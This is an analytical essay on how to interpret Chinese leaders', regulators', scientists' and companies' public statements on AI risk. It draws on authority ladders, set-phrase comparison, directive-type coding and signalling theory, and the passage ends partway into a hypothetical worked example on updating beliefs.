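# How to Read Chinese Official and Industry Statements on AI Risk

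## Who speaks about AI risk in China and what limits them

Chinese leaders, ministries, scientists and AI companies often speak publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, from fraud and false information to loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. Governments and researchers elsewhere follow these statements because China builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, and because international rules that left China out would bind only part of the industry. The statements are difficult to interpret because the people who make them work under a ruling party that censors publications and decides which AI services may reach the public, and many of them also have products to sell.

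On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a keynote that called for keeping AI under human control. Observers interpreted the speech differently. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) recount that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Paul Triolo called those remarks groundbreaking. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, granted that Xi had used all the right words but described the speech as part of a "largely self-serving" campaign to make China look like a responsible leader. Alvin Wang Graylin came away from talks with people close to Chinese regulators believing that "safety" among them means, in practice, security and control of information.

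These readings can be true at the same time. Xi may well fear loss of control and also want credit abroad for saying so. To weigh them, a reader needs to know what the speaker has the power to decide and what consequences the speaker would face for saying something else.

### The speakers, from the top down

Xi sets the direction of AI policy and has the final say, and nobody in the Chinese system can publicly overrule him, but he seems to leave the details to others. Sheehan (2024) reconstructed how the country's first two AI regulations came about in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* and found no sign that Xi helped to write them.

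The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Party, sits below him. It holds study sessions where an expert briefs the members and Xi gives remarks. Two sessions, in 2018 and April 2025, dealt specifically with AI. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Triolo explains that the sessions inform the leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Outsiders see only the account that Xinhua, the state news agency, releases afterwards.

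The State Council is China's cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang. It issues regulations that are binding nationwide, and its yearly legislative plan assigns drafting work to specific bodies. It formally answers to the national legislature but in practice follows the Party leadership. The ministries beneath it make rules in their own fields. The foreign ministry, whose statements foreigners see most often, has no authority over what AI laboratories do.

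The main regulator for most AI companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as a merged Party and state body. It makes rules, grants licences and imposes punishments like a ministry, but it sits under the Party's Central Committee, not the State Council. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* calls it the executive arm of a commission that Xi chairs. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC guides TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, whose documents specify what a company must check before it offers a chatbot to the public.

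State think tanks advise regulators and test AI systems. The best known in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works for the industry ministry and evaluates AI models. It cannot issue binding rules, though regulators ask such think tanks to work out possible ones.

University scientists have no formal power either, but several of the most prominent run state-backed laboratories. Huang Tiejun of Peking University chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou's laboratory may be the country's most capable tester of advanced models, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another developer's model before release. Some of these institutions also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's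 self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Company executives rank lowest, but they alone decide from day to day what their engineers test and when to release a model. They answer to investors and the CAC, and some also answer to the state as a shareholder. DeepSeek, for example, is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues.

A speaker's rank is a poor guide to where a policy began. Sheehan found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did most of the work of shaping the early AI rules. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms put riders in danger. Within a year, public anger over it had led to clauses on workers' schedules in a regulation that began as a measure against unwelcome online content. Technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis".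 A professor's speech can therefore be an early sign of a rule, though most speeches don't lead to one.

### What a speaker has to lose

Officials, and many of the scientists who run state institutions, are Party members. The Party's disciplinary regulations allow it to punish members, up to expulsion, for "improper discussion" of the leadership's major policies, whether in print, in lectures or at forums. Officials who talk about AI risk usually keep to wording their superiors have already used. An outsider can infer very little about what officials think of a danger from their silence about it.

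Journalists need the state's permission to work, since the CAC approves press cards and licences for online news. Propaganda departments also send editors unpublished instructions on what to cover and how. State media is therefore a better record of what the Party wants people to notice than of opinion. Sheehan describes how a prominent article about a problem can draw lower-level regulators' attention to it or prompt companies to leave a line of business. Such articles sometimes build support for a coming measure and sometimes justify one already taken, and their dates help show which.

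Companies depend on the state for permission and for favours. Before a firm can legally launch a model to the public, it must file the model with the CAC and pass its tests. Relations with the regulator can go badly wrong. In 2021 the ride-hailing company DiDi sold shares in New York, reportedly after the CAC had asked it to wait. Two days later the CAC opened a security review, and the following year it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on grounds of national security. DigiChina suspects the motive had more to do with politics than data security. According to Graylin, the favours local governments give AI firms include office space, some computing power and, often most valuable, access to city and provincial leaders.

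An executive in this position has good reason to repeat official language about risk and to avoid raising new dangers that might lead to new rules. Graylin reports that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. Commercial interests can also encourage warnings about risk. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who leads Tsinghua University's AI institute, is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems. The company may benefit when he warns that AI systems are fragile.

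Foreign audiences may also influence what Chinese speakers say about AI risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share international worries now that Chinese models are close to the frontier and compete for foreign users. Scientists may have a similar but weaker motive. The blogger logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, finds it plausible that some of them talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted experts, especially those whose interest is recent and thin. But logogram rejects the idea that such talk exists mainly to fool foreigners, because most of the statements in that survey were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. That argument is strong for those statements, but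 it does not cover a keynote before visiting heads of state or a company pledge issued in English.

According to logogram, intellectuals have considerable leeway on their own subjects until the top leadership forms a clear opinion, and what they choose to say during that time is some indication of what they think. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, though a pause was never Chinese policy. Zhang told the World Internet Conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Once the leadership settles on a line, an expert may simply be passing on a message. Xi has now spoken of loss of control himself, so a scientist who raises it today takes less of a risk than Zhang did, and the statement is weaker evidence of what the scientist thinks.

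### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and official usage extends it to the security of the political system. English translators have to choose between the two words. In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked, "当算法参与决策,安全如何保障?" The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), an AI translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?" An English reader of the first version may think of hackers or hostile states, while a reader of the second will probably think of a machine that malfunctions.

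Officials have long said that AI must be "controllable" (可控), but this term is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's forum that it can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that this ambiguity was misleading people abroad. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment had seen Chinese and foreign thinking growing more alike. Colville replied that official "AI safety" puts political security and control of information first. His main evidence was a standard for generative AI that the authorities released in March 2025. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against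 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's suggested some, including government-sponsored ones. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, and Colville concluded that "safety" probably means the same thing in the pledge as in the standard.

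He wrongly places the CAC directly under the propaganda department, although Zhuang's second post does link the two. But other readers largely agree with him about the content of the rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the successive versions, and says in its note on the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that the text mainly aims to stop output "the Communist Party finds objectionable". That category includes bullying and copyright infringement as well as criticism of one-party rule. In an earlier note, CSET points out that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar everywhere.

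Colville's case is strong on what a chatbot must pass before the Chinese public may use it, but weaker on what Chinese officials and engineers worry about in general. In any country, rules for public chatbots would focus on what the chatbots say, and an evasive answer about Uyghurs cannot show whether the same company also tests its models for help with cyberattacks. Still, in conversations a year later, Graylin found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, which lends Colville's case some support. Triolo, at the same conference, thought the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen.

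### Shanghai and Wuzhen

Many of the statements foreigners quote come from two state-run conferences. One, the World AI Conference (WAIC), has met in Shanghai since 2018. Its hosts in 2025 included the foreign ministry, the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the CAC and the city government, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). Senior city and Party officials oversaw the planning, and national leaders issued invitations. WAIC is also a trade fair. The 2026 conference drew more than 1,100 companies and about 20 billion yuan in intended purchases, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the conference grew from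 a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's ideas on global governance. Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt spoke there in earlier years, but no comparable Western figure appeared in 2026.

Organisers have less control over speakers away from the main stage. Universities and companies organise many of the smaller forums. *From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, records that Tsinghua ran one in 2026 with Huawei as co-organiser, and that the programme listed the conference's organising office as "guiding organization". At the attached academic conference, researchers propose their own workshops and speakers, though WAICA 2026's *Call for Workshop Proposals* tells them to plan for review and "risk control". Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America who attended in 2026, heard careful language from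 officials and academics on the main stage and more searching discussion in the side rooms.

The CAC's influence is more visible at the World Internet Conference, which has met in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, since 2014. The conference has called itself an international organisation since 2022, and its founders include Alibaba, Tencent and a global association of mobile operators, but Zhuang, the CAC's director, was its chair when China Daily (2025) reported on its council. According to China Daily's guide for participants, guests register with a personal invitation code and submit a résumé, and the organisers pay for their rooms and meals. The organisers also choose the subject, and for November 2026 they chose open-source AI, as Xinhua reported in *China's World Internet Conference summit to focus on open-source AI* (2026). Li Qiang promised the opening session that China would keep pursuing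 open innovation.

A warning from either stage shows that the organisers were willing to let people hear it. How much more it shows depends on whether policy or laboratory practice changed in response. A policy response could be a binding rule, a new condition for releasing models or a body with the power to inspect them. A response from laboratories would appear in the tests that companies run and the models they hold back. One can happen without the other, since regulators may leave a rule unenforced and a laboratory may test for a danger that no regulator has mentioned.

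## How to read the text by its source, set phrases and wording

An analyst has to work out whose views a statement represents and what in it is new before checking whether it led to anything. Outsiders have long studied Communist governments this way because published texts were often all they had. Analysts of China rank texts by the authority behind them, compare the fixed wording of successive documents, and sort instructions by how much freedom they leave to lower officials. More recently, some have trained software to detect changes in the priorities of the Party's newspaper.

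### Ranking texts by authority

The Party decides who may speak in its name, so the choice of speaker or format is part of the message. Godwin and Miller use this assumption in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013) to interpret Chinese threats of military force. They call a statement authoritative when it represents the leadership as a whole, which excludes most of what censors merely allow into print. Their ranking has three parallel scales.

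| Rung | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| Third | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Statement by the foreign ministry's spokesman | "Observer" article |
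| Lowest | Provincial Party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry press briefing | Other columns with semi-official bylines |

*People's Daily* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editorials and "Commentator" articles represent the Committee's views. Columns under pen names such as "Observer" carry less weight, though more than ordinary articles. Signed opinion pieces and news reports fall outside this ranking. A leader's words are most reliable when Chinese state media have published them, because officials will have checked the text and any translation.

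The border war with Vietnam is one of Godwin and Miller's main examples. In late July 1978 regional officials protested about incidents on the border. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in talks in August and September, and *People's Daily* published its first authoritative comment on 4 September. By late October the foreign ministry was protesting in its own name. The language then became sharper too. On 7 November the ministry warned Vietnam not to mistake China's restraint for weakness, and three days later *People's Daily*, in its first editorial on the border, told Vietnam not to ignore China's warnings. Another editorial, on 25 December, ended with the words "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance." China attacked on 17 February 1979.

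Godwin and Miller believe that the November editorial showed China was prepared to use force, and that it had decided to do so by the time of the December one. The first came just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and the second came during Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia. The ladder showed how serious Beijing was, but a reader who followed only the border incidents would have misunderstood the quarrel.

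Beijing can also issue most of the warnings on the ladder and then stop. In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called the island's relations with the mainland "special state-to-state" ties. *People's Daily* ran six "Commentator" articles on the crisis between 7 and 16 September, and senior generals declared that the army was ready. The warnings then died down within days, and no attack followed. Godwin and Miller name nine main episodes of this kind of signalling between 1950 and 2004, four of which ended in fighting. The other five do not prove the method wrong, since a government that gets its way by threatening has no need to attack. But they suggest that the ladder is more useful for judging how serious a threat is than for predicting what China will do.

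Godwin and Miller add that the source of a warning matters more than its wording. Low-level writers also tell foreigners not to "turn a deaf ear", but the phrase means much less coming from them.

Ranking speakers this way is just as useful for statements on AI. Xi's keynote in Shanghai ranks at the top, and a speech by the head of the CAC ranks roughly with those of ministers. Professors and company executives who speak at the same conference fall outside the ranking, however prominent they are.

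Inferring action from rank is harder in technology policy. A government making a military threat tells another government what to stop doing, and everyone can see whether an attack follows. Xi named no condition or deadline when he called for AI to be kept under human control. The ladder also has a separate column for the foreign ministry, which has no authority over AI laboratories. For domestic policy, a document's legal rank is probably a better guide. Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by State Council regulations and then the rules of individual ministries.

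Beijing can also apply pressure without mentioning the dispute behind it. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Carter 2021) describes how China restricted imports of Philippine bananas during a 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. Inspectors said they had found pests, and a state-owned travel agency suspended tours to the Philippines, citing safety. Beijing never officially connected either step to the reef, so someone who tracked only the protests and editorials about it would have missed both measures. Technology regulators can do the same, as the DiDi case suggests.

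### Comparing set phrases

Chinese officials rely on set phrases (*tifa*, 提法) that the leadership approves and lower officials repeat. Since repetition is normal, analysts assume that a change is deliberate. They compare a new text with the previous one of the same kind, such as this year's government work report with last year's, and mark what the drafters added, dropped or moved to a more or less prominent place. They then check whether the change appears in other authoritative texts, because one unusual phrase may be only a drafter's choice.

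For years Beijing had named two conditions under which it might use force against Taiwan: a declaration of independence by Taiwan, or foreign intervention to support one. A February 2000 policy paper added a third, that Taiwan refused indefinitely to negotiate. Godwin and Miller record that a deputy head of the government's Taiwan office cited the new condition as a warning four years later, so it was more than a passing phrase.

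Replacing one phrase with another can matter even more. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, *People's Daily* promised to uphold "whatever decisions Chairman Mao made". In May 1978 it carried an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao's word no longer counted as one. In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) consider this change an early sign of the economic reforms that began in late 1978. A reader in 1978, without their hindsight, would have had less reason to be confident.

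The method works badly when officials want to hide a change. China introduced its strict COVID-19 controls in 2020 as a measure against an epidemic, but when it lifted them in December 2022, it spoke of economic growth and social stability. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) uses this case to show that a reversal may share few words with the policy it ends. It also points out that two directives on unrelated subjects can look alike because officials fill both with the same set phrases.

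Even experts often disagree about what a change in wording means. Chang and colleagues had two experts compare 119 pairs of earlier and later directives and decide whether the later text continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or dealt with a different policy. They chose the same answer 76 per cent of the time. But in the 20 pairs where both thought the policy had been continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which of the three only seven times. Reversals were easier to recognise, because a text that repeals an earlier document usually names it. Given this disagreement, analysts should be cautious about reading a great deal into one softened phrase. A slogan can also disappear while the policy goes on, as happened with Made in China 2025.

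Chang and colleagues then trained a language model on 1,000 pairs labelled by experts and applied it to Chinese AI directives from 1980 to 2024. In the years under Xi, it found 1,147 cases of broadening, 86 of narrowing and 18 reversals. They conclude that Chinese AI policy has not tightened as steadily as Western media often suggest, but this doesn't follow from the figures, because their definition of broadening includes new obligations and stricter requirements. A directive that made more companies register their models, for example, would count as broadening. The figures show that the state kept adding to its AI policy, but not how much of what it added was restrictive.

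The same comparison works between languages. Officials check the English versions of important texts, so somebody chose or at least accepted any difference from the Chinese. The Party's Propaganda Department, for instance, now calls itself the Publicity Department in English, while its Chinese name (宣传部) has stayed the same. The new name was evidently meant for foreigners. The foreign ministry's choice of "security" for *anquan* in its summary of Xi's July 2026 speech is harder to interpret. It may reflect what officials mean by the word, or only a translator's habit. An analyst should therefore start from the Chinese and treat the English as evidence of how Beijing wants to sound abroad.

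### Sorting directives by how much they leave open

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the study of paired directives, has also studied how central authorities use vague and clear language. Ang assumes that vague wording often has a purpose, and sorts directives into three main types. Grey directives are ambiguous about what officials may do, or encourage them to experiment. Black directives clearly endorse an action, and red directives clearly forbid one.

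In 1979 the State Council issued a grey directive on rural businesses owned by village collectives. It neither approved nor banned them, but told local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. The businesses did well, and in 1984 a black directive called on officials to help improve them. Ang's example of a red directive is a 2011 decision that capped China's yearly water use at 670 billion cubic metres and made compliance part of officials' evaluations.

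To see how common each type was, Ang collected 4,923 directives issued between 1978 and 2017 by the State Council and the General Office of the Party's Central Committee. After reading more than 190 of them closely, Ang listed 184 words that signal flexibility, approval or restriction. Software scored each directive by how often these words appeared, adjusting for length, and a clustering algorithm set the cut-off points between types. Of the directives, 23 per cent were grey, 20 per cent black and 14 per cent red. The other 43 per cent were neutral, mostly routine notices with few of the listed words. Black and red directives together outnumbered grey ones, which contradicts the common view that Beijing governs mainly through vague slogans.

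Rules for new industries, a group that includes AI, e-commerce and ride-hailing, were the greyest, at 59 per cent. A vague passage on AI risk in a central document is therefore weak evidence that leaders don't care about it. They may want ministries and cities to try different approaches first, or they may have failed to agree among themselves. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The data end in 2017, before China's first rules on algorithms and synthetic media.

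Long plans often contain both firm orders and vague suggestions, so a single label for the whole document hides the difference. *CAPC-CG*, by Sun, Chang and colleagues including Ang (2026), labels paragraphs separately instead. Its collection, first released in 2025, contains 337,038 central laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to March 2023, divided into about 3.3 million paragraphs. It adds two colours to Ang's three. Yellow marks orders that put officials under pressure, for example with binding targets or deadlines, and charcoal marks clear orders that leave the method open.

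Three trained researchers labelled about 6,000 paragraphs by hand. By the end of their training, their agreement had reached a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Sun and colleagues then used these labels to train GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the rest. On test paragraphs, the model was right 91 per cent of the time about whether a text contained an order for officials to act, a ban on acting, or no instruction. It gave orders to act the right colour 87.5 per cent of the time, and its most common errors involved charcoal and grey.

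The model also finds too many prohibitions. It tends to mislabel a power to punish other people as a ban on officials, and sometimes a ban on companies as a ban on the state. The published error figures imply that nearly half of the test paragraphs it marked red were not red. Anyone using the collection to count prohibitions on AI would need to check them by hand.

A short passage about the State Council's 2017 plan for AI shows how the labelling works. It describes the plan as a far-sighted strategy, then tells officials to strengthen leadership, improve working arrangements and keep a close watch on their tasks, "seeing the blueprint through to the end". The coder first asks who has to act. Officials do, so the passage counts as a directive. It orders action and forbids nothing, which rules out red. The words 必须 ("must") and 紧盯任务 ("watch the tasks closely") add pressure, and the passage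 does not invite officials to choose their own method. The label is therefore yellow, as it is in Sun and colleagues' coding. The nearest match in Ang's three-colour scheme would be black.

In the Chinese text, officials are also asked to work "in the spirit of hammering nails" (以钉钉子的精神), one of Xi's stock phrases. Sun and colleagues translate it as "in a rigorous and persistent manner", which is accurate enough but doesn't show English readers that the wording echoes Xi.

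A yellow label on this passage shows that the centre wanted officials to carry out the plan, but not whether it backed the plan's safety provisions as strongly as its industry targets. The scheme has a more serious limitation for AI, because it counts only instructions to the state. A clause that required developers to test their chatbots would be labelled "no directive" unless it also gave a government body something to do, such as inspecting the results. Much of AI safety regulation consists of duties for companies, so the count would leave out many of the most important clauses.

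### Predicting change from the newspaper

Chan and Zhong built the Policy Change Index, software that imitates a longtime reader of *People's Daily*. Such a reader learns to tell which articles belong on the front page. If the reader suddenly starts getting this wrong, the editors' priorities have probably changed. Chan and Zhong assume that the newspaper often changes before policy does, because the Party uses it to prepare officials and the public for what is coming.

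They gathered 1.9 million articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, about 12 per cent of them from the front page. For each quarter, they trained a neural network on most of the articles from the previous five years. The network had to guess from an article's text and a few other details, such as its length, whether it had appeared on the front page. Chan and Zhong then tested the network on articles they had held back from the same five years and on articles from the new quarter. The index is the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign:

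PCI = | F1(previous five years) − F1(new quarter) |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the network finds most of the real front-page articles and wrongly picks few others. If the network scored 0.70 on the older articles and 0.50 on the new ones, the index would be 0.20. An unexpected improvement would raise the index just as much as a decline.

The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and a slowdown in the mid-2000s. It gave no warning of the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in secret, or of the 2008 economic stimulus, which the government didn't publicise beforehand. It also can't detect events that *People's Daily* hardly covers. On 4 June 1989, the paper printed one article of just over a hundred words about the suppression of the Tiananmen protests.

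These successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because Chan and Zhong built the index long after the events. They settled on a five-year window after trying other lengths. The network's representations of word meanings came from *People's Daily* articles up to 2017, so even the version that "predicted" 1958 used some information from later decades, as they acknowledge. A forecast made at the time is better evidence. In *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, Zhong (2024) reports that the index indicated China would make no substantial concessions in trade talks with the United States, two weeks before the talks collapsed. But this is only one case, and it was chosen by one of the index's inventors.

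The index is probably the least useful of the four methods for AI risk. A rise shows that the front page has changed, but someone still has to read the articles to find out what changed. AI policy would also have to change the front page a good deal to move the index, and a new testing rule for chatbots is unlikely to do that.

### Whether officials act on what they hear

All these methods detect what the leadership wants officials to hear, which may differ from what it will fund or enforce. The South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily* recounts that the Party called in 2013 for the market to play "the decisive role in resource allocation" and wrote the phrase into its constitution in 2017. Comparing set phrases would correctly show that this one had risen in status, but not whether markets had more influence in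 2017 than in 2013.

A change in instructions is in a sense a change in policy, whatever the leaders privately believe, because telling officials what to do is a large part of how China is run. A central directive goes down to local Party committees and governments, which can order their departments to carry it out, and some directives tie officials' performance reviews to the results. The number of rural enterprises jumped after the black directive of 1984, although they had been doing well before it.

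How far this reply holds depends on the text and on the officials who receive it. Ang notes that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has made many officials prefer doing nothing to taking a risk. They will find it hard to ignore an order that names the body responsible, sets a deadline and makes someone answer for failure. A *People's Daily* editorial leaves them more discretion. A speech to foreign visitors may give them nothing to do, in which case it could be cheap talk, meaning that the speaker risks little by saying it, whether or not it is true. A specific order is also easier to check, because a reader can see after the deadline whether the money, the inspections or the penalties followed.

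## How much a statement should change one's mind

A statement is evidence of a plan or a worry only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it without that plan or worry. Chinese officials would probably praise safe AI whether or not they meant to regulate it, so the praise alone should change an outsider's opinion very little. Political scientists have studied how a sincere speaker can stand out from an insincere one, mostly in disputes between states.

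### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so its rivals discount what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements more credible. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that people at home will punish them if they back down. This does them little harm if they keep the promise. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops, and they can't recover that expense whatever happens later.

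In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledged but did not explain.

In its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, CSET applied the idea to AI, using a longer list of four signals.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
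|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if the sender breaks the commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

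A policy statement constrains a leader only if somebody can punish the leader for breaking it, which is doubtful in China. Voters can't remove Xi, and censors control how much people can complain. According to Lawfare, people can raise worries about AI such as job losses and scams, especially if they frame them as responsible governance, but open hostility to AI would have difficulty emerging.

Foreign governments can punish a broken promise by refusing to trust the next one, but this may not be enough to make a government keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that a damaged reputation may matter little compared with what a government could gain from very powerful AI. A government's aims can also change after it has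 signalled them, because new leaders take over or greater power tempts the current ones. Both problems apply equally to Chinese promises.

Sunk costs are easier to find in China, but they show only that the sender wants something, not what it wants. The registration and testing that China requires for public chatbots would count as a sunk cost on CSET's list. Because the tests mostly concern forbidden content, they are strong evidence that Beijing cares about content but weak evidence that it worries about loss of control. CSET also cautions that some signals are unintended and that companies may assess costs differently from governments. A Chinese laboratory that holds back a model may not be signaling anything on Beijing's behalf.

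### Public agreement and private belief

The Chinese state also spends heavily on messages that few people believe. Haifeng Huang, a political scientist, has argued that crude propaganda works mainly as a display of strength, because only a powerful government could impose it on everyone.

Huang first tested this on students taking compulsory political courses at a Chinese university. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) describes the study of the same name. Only 8 per cent of the students said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Huang used what students remembered to measure how much propaganda they had absorbed, and compared students of similar academic standing and background. Those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. The blogger wondered whether abler students might judge the state's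 strength more accurately. A reader signing as "HF" replied that comparing students of similar standing deals with this, but it does so only partly, because students still chose how much attention to give the courses.

Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) avoided that problem by assigning the propaganda at random. In April 2016, Huang split 598 people recruited online into four groups. Three groups each read a real text: a poem idolising Xi, an editorial attacking a businessman who had criticised him, or a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala. The fourth read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the country and the government, and said whether they would join a "collective walk", a common euphemism for a protest.

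Willingness to protest was 0.069 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who had read propaganda. They also thought worse of the country and its government, although the gala report on its own made no clear difference to opinions. The effects were small, and the drop in willingness to protest was only marginally significant for two of the three texts. More engaging material can persuade people. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* found that emotional nationalist videos increased anti-foreign feeling, and the effect was still there five to seven days later.

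None of these texts was about AI, and a technical document on AI risk has little in common with a poem to Xi. Still, Huang's argument suggests that when dozens of officials and executives say AI must stay under human control, they may be showing that the Party can get them to say it.

Researchers have also tried to measure how far Chinese citizens hide their opinions. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November, with quotas to match the census. They first asked directly about support for the leadership. Then they used a list experiment, which lets people keep their views private by asking only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. One group saw three harmless statements, and the other saw the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for Xi's leadership. If the first group agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second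 with 2.2, the difference suggests that about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

When asked directly in June, 94 per cent of respondents said they supported Xi. The list method put the figure between 65 and 70 per cent. Between 85 and 89 per cent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50 per cent under the list method. On average, direct answers overstated support by more than 25 percentage points, and the true gap may be larger, since some respondents may have feared surveillance even when answering the list. But an earlier list experiment found no gap, and another found one of 5 to 14 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

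The method gives a reason to discount public agreement with any official line, whether it warns or reassures. A scientist who says that development comes first may also be repeating what the leadership wants to hear. But an analyst can't just subtract 25 points from Chinese experts' agreement with Xi about AI, because loyalty to the leader is a far more sensitive subject than AI risk. The method also gives only a share of a large group, so it can't show whether a particular official is sincere.

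### Who the text is for

A text written for the people who will carry it out is better evidence of coming policy than one written for foreigners. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) used this idea to interpret the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. They considered four kinds of evidence on whether the framework was mainly diplomacy or a guide to future rules.

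Where and when the framework came out affects how much it should change a reader's mind. TC260 published it in September 2025 during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. At the United Nations General Assembly the following week, China presented a different, vaguer initiative. The framework was released with an official English translation, which suggests that Beijing also wanted foreigners to read it. Its contributors included Chinese standards experts, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, many of whom would have to write or follow any resulting rules.

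The last piece of evidence was that TC260 had acted on the first version. Four months after publishing it, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version was "primarily domestically focused".

The track record is the strongest of the four, because it links an earlier text to what TC260 later did. But labelling synthetic images has little to do with loss of control. The record shows that the framework leads to rules on some of its subjects, but not whether these will include the most extreme dangers. The translation is the weakest, since it takes little effort and could be meant for foreign customers as much as for foreign governments.

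A text can also serve both audiences. Alex Colville of the China Media Project quotes an official commentary's claim that the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Sheehan and Singer accept that China hoped to lead by example. If Chinese companies have to follow strict rules to win that trust, the rules are real even though the motive is commercial.

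### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that within two years China will require developers to test models for severe dangers before release, beyond the content checks it already demands. A senior leader then gives a speech calling for safe and controllable AI. The analyst judges that such a speech was 90 per cent likely if the requirement is coming and 70 per cent likely even if it isn't, because leaders have other reasons to give one.

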